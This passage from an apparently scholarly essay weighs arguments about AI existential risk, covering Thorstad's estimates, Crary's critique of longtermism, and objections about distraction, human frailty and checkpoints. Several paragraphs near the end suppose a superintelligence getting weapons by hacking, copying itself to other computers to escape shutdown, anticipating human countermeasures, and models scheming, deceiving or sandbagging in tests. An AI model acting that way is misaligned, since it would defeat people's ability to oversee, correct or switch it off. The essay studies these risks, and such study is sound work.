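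The objection is a good one against Bostrom's calculation but, like Müller's charge of fanaticism, it does not apply to someone who puts the risk at a few per cent. It is harder to judge the intermediate case of someone who agrees with Thorstad but allows a 1 per cent chance that Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent is right. The risk is then at least 0.05 per cent, about 2,500 times Thorstad's figure. This humility is sensible, but the same reasoning could make almost any frightening story that nobody can rule out look urgent. Justifying concern in this way requires a positive reason to give Carlsmith's estimate even a 1 per cent chance of being right.

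Seth Lazar, a philosopher who spoke at the same workshop, argued that people should deal with the risks of existing systems and gradual improvements to them before risks that depend on a major scientific breakthrough. His reason is that nobody can reduce a technology's risks at a reasonable cost without understanding it, not that existing systems have higher stakes. For the risks that depend on a breakthrough, he recommends resilient institutions and researchers who can adapt as they learn more. This is good advice if there will be time to learn after the breakthrough, but anyone who expects a very fast takeoff will think there may not be.

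### Crary's objection to the whole discussion

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research, thinks that philosophers have done harm by discussing AI in these terms. In October 2025 she gave a public lecture at University College Dublin, which advertised it as "If you're not outraged about AI, you're not paying attention" (UCD 2025). The Royal Institute of Philosophy lists the lecture in the January 2026 issue of its journal *Philosophy* as "Longtermism is Ideological Cover for the Harms of AI". Because it was an invited lecture, it is weaker evidence of what referees think than an ordinary article would be.

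She mainly criticizes longtermism. In an excerpt published by Public Seminar (2026), she argues that longtermists present artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the most important and perhaps the most dangerous project in history. In her view, this gives AI companies a moral excuse for the harm they do now, such as exploiting workers, spreading racial bias and using enormous amounts of energy and water.

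Part of her case is historical. Crary thinks longtermism came before effective altruism, a movement that tries to make charity do as much good as possible, though people usually describe longtermism as an offshoot of that movement. She traces longtermism to an email list on which "Extropians" discussed using technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. Bostrom joined the list as a graduate student and introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In a shorter talk on the same theme, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary 2026), she adds that technology billionaires fund the institutes where such ideas develop. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, received $650 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

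This history of funding by wealthy donors helps explain why the subject attracted so much attention, but it has no bearing on whether the premises are true.

Crary objects on ethical grounds to adding up the wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Someone who judges futures by that total has to prefer trillions of barely tolerable lives, spread across space, to eight billion people living well on Earth for thousands of years before peacefully dying out. She also thinks such sums hide injustices that people can recognise only if they know the history behind them. These are serious objections to longtermism, but people don't have to be longtermists to worry about a catastrophe that would kill people alive today, as the Global Priorities Institute had pointed out in its research agenda.

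She also doubts that language models will lead to AGI. She argues that they would need agency to improve themselves explosively, and that agency includes being able to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Müller and Cannon relied on a similar idea, and the same reply applies: a machine could be very capable without ever questioning its goals.

It also seems odd to call the argument for catastrophe a cover for building AGI, since anyone who accepts the argument has a strong reason not to build it. Crary recognises that Yudkowsky, for one, wants to halt the research. Her charge applies better to people who warn that AGI could kill everyone and then insist on building it themselves. The organisers of the Australian workshop noticed that leaders of nearly all the major AI companies had warned of catastrophe in 2023, yet by 2024 all of those companies were openly pursuing AGI.

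### Three popular objections

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three objections that appear mostly in newspapers, interviews and blogs, and conclude that none is a compelling reason to give the risk less attention. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue. The paper also states that hardly any scholarly work rigorously develops the case against existential risk from AI, and names Müller and Cannon as an exception. This was out of date by 2025, because Gallow, Thorstad and others had published detailed criticisms in *Philosophical Studies*, which the paper's verdict does not cover.

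The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does today. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, and turns the attention of companies and politicians to the future. They answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. But legislators had spent time passing the vetoed bill, which gives the distraction argument some support. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased, though it might have grown faster without that talk.

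An experiment can deal with that problem by comparing people who have heard the stories with people who have not. Pattison mentions an April 2025 article that reported a controlled study of more than 10,000 participants and concluded that stories about existential risk do not distract attention from AI's immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but legislators and funders have limited time and money and may have to choose between the two concerns. The study also does not answer Crary's charge, because an executive can be fully aware of a harm and still think that AGI is important enough to excuse it.

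According to the argument from human frailty, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, biased, greedy or badly informed. Since we already have reasons to reduce those failings, there is little need to study takeovers by superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues give a reply that seems right. If "frailty" means recognisable failings, AI may be dangerous even without it, since researchers working separately could each behave reasonably and still produce something dangerous together. If the word covers every decision that turns out badly, then the claim that frailty is the only source of danger is true of all technology and uninformative. Either way, people may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

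The checkpoints argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous machine. They could decline to build it, keep control of the resources it needs, deny it weapons or switch it off. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the first point when he advised against building a "Doomsday Computer". Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints are unpromising because a superintelligence could get weapons by hacking and copy itself to other computers. Deciding not to build one is more promising, but people would have to recognise the danger and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory took part.

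The reconstruction makes this objection easier to resist than it should be, because it concludes only that people can prevent disaster, which almost nobody denies. The interesting question is how likely they are to do so. As with the survival stories, several unreliable checkpoints could together offer good protection, unless they all failed for the same reason, such as the machine anticipating what people would do. Stenseke's doubts about discussing control in public also rest on the possibility that a machine could anticipate people in this way.

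How much people can rely on checkpoints therefore depends partly on whether they would notice a dangerous system in time. Pattison's July 2025 newsletter also lists new tests for scheming, deception and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly in a test). Evidence that models do these things supports Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of alignment and gives people less reason to trust models' good behaviour. Serious unauthorised action by an AI agent outside a test could be stronger evidence, since nobody would have designed the situation to provoke it.

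Such evidence has much less bearing on whether a system could permanently disempower humanity. If it made Thorstad certain that alignment was as hard as Carlsmith's premise requires, and he kept his other estimates, his overall estimate would rise a thousandfold, to only about 0.02 per cent. The evidence also could not establish the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because that claim requires every later step to be close to certain as well.
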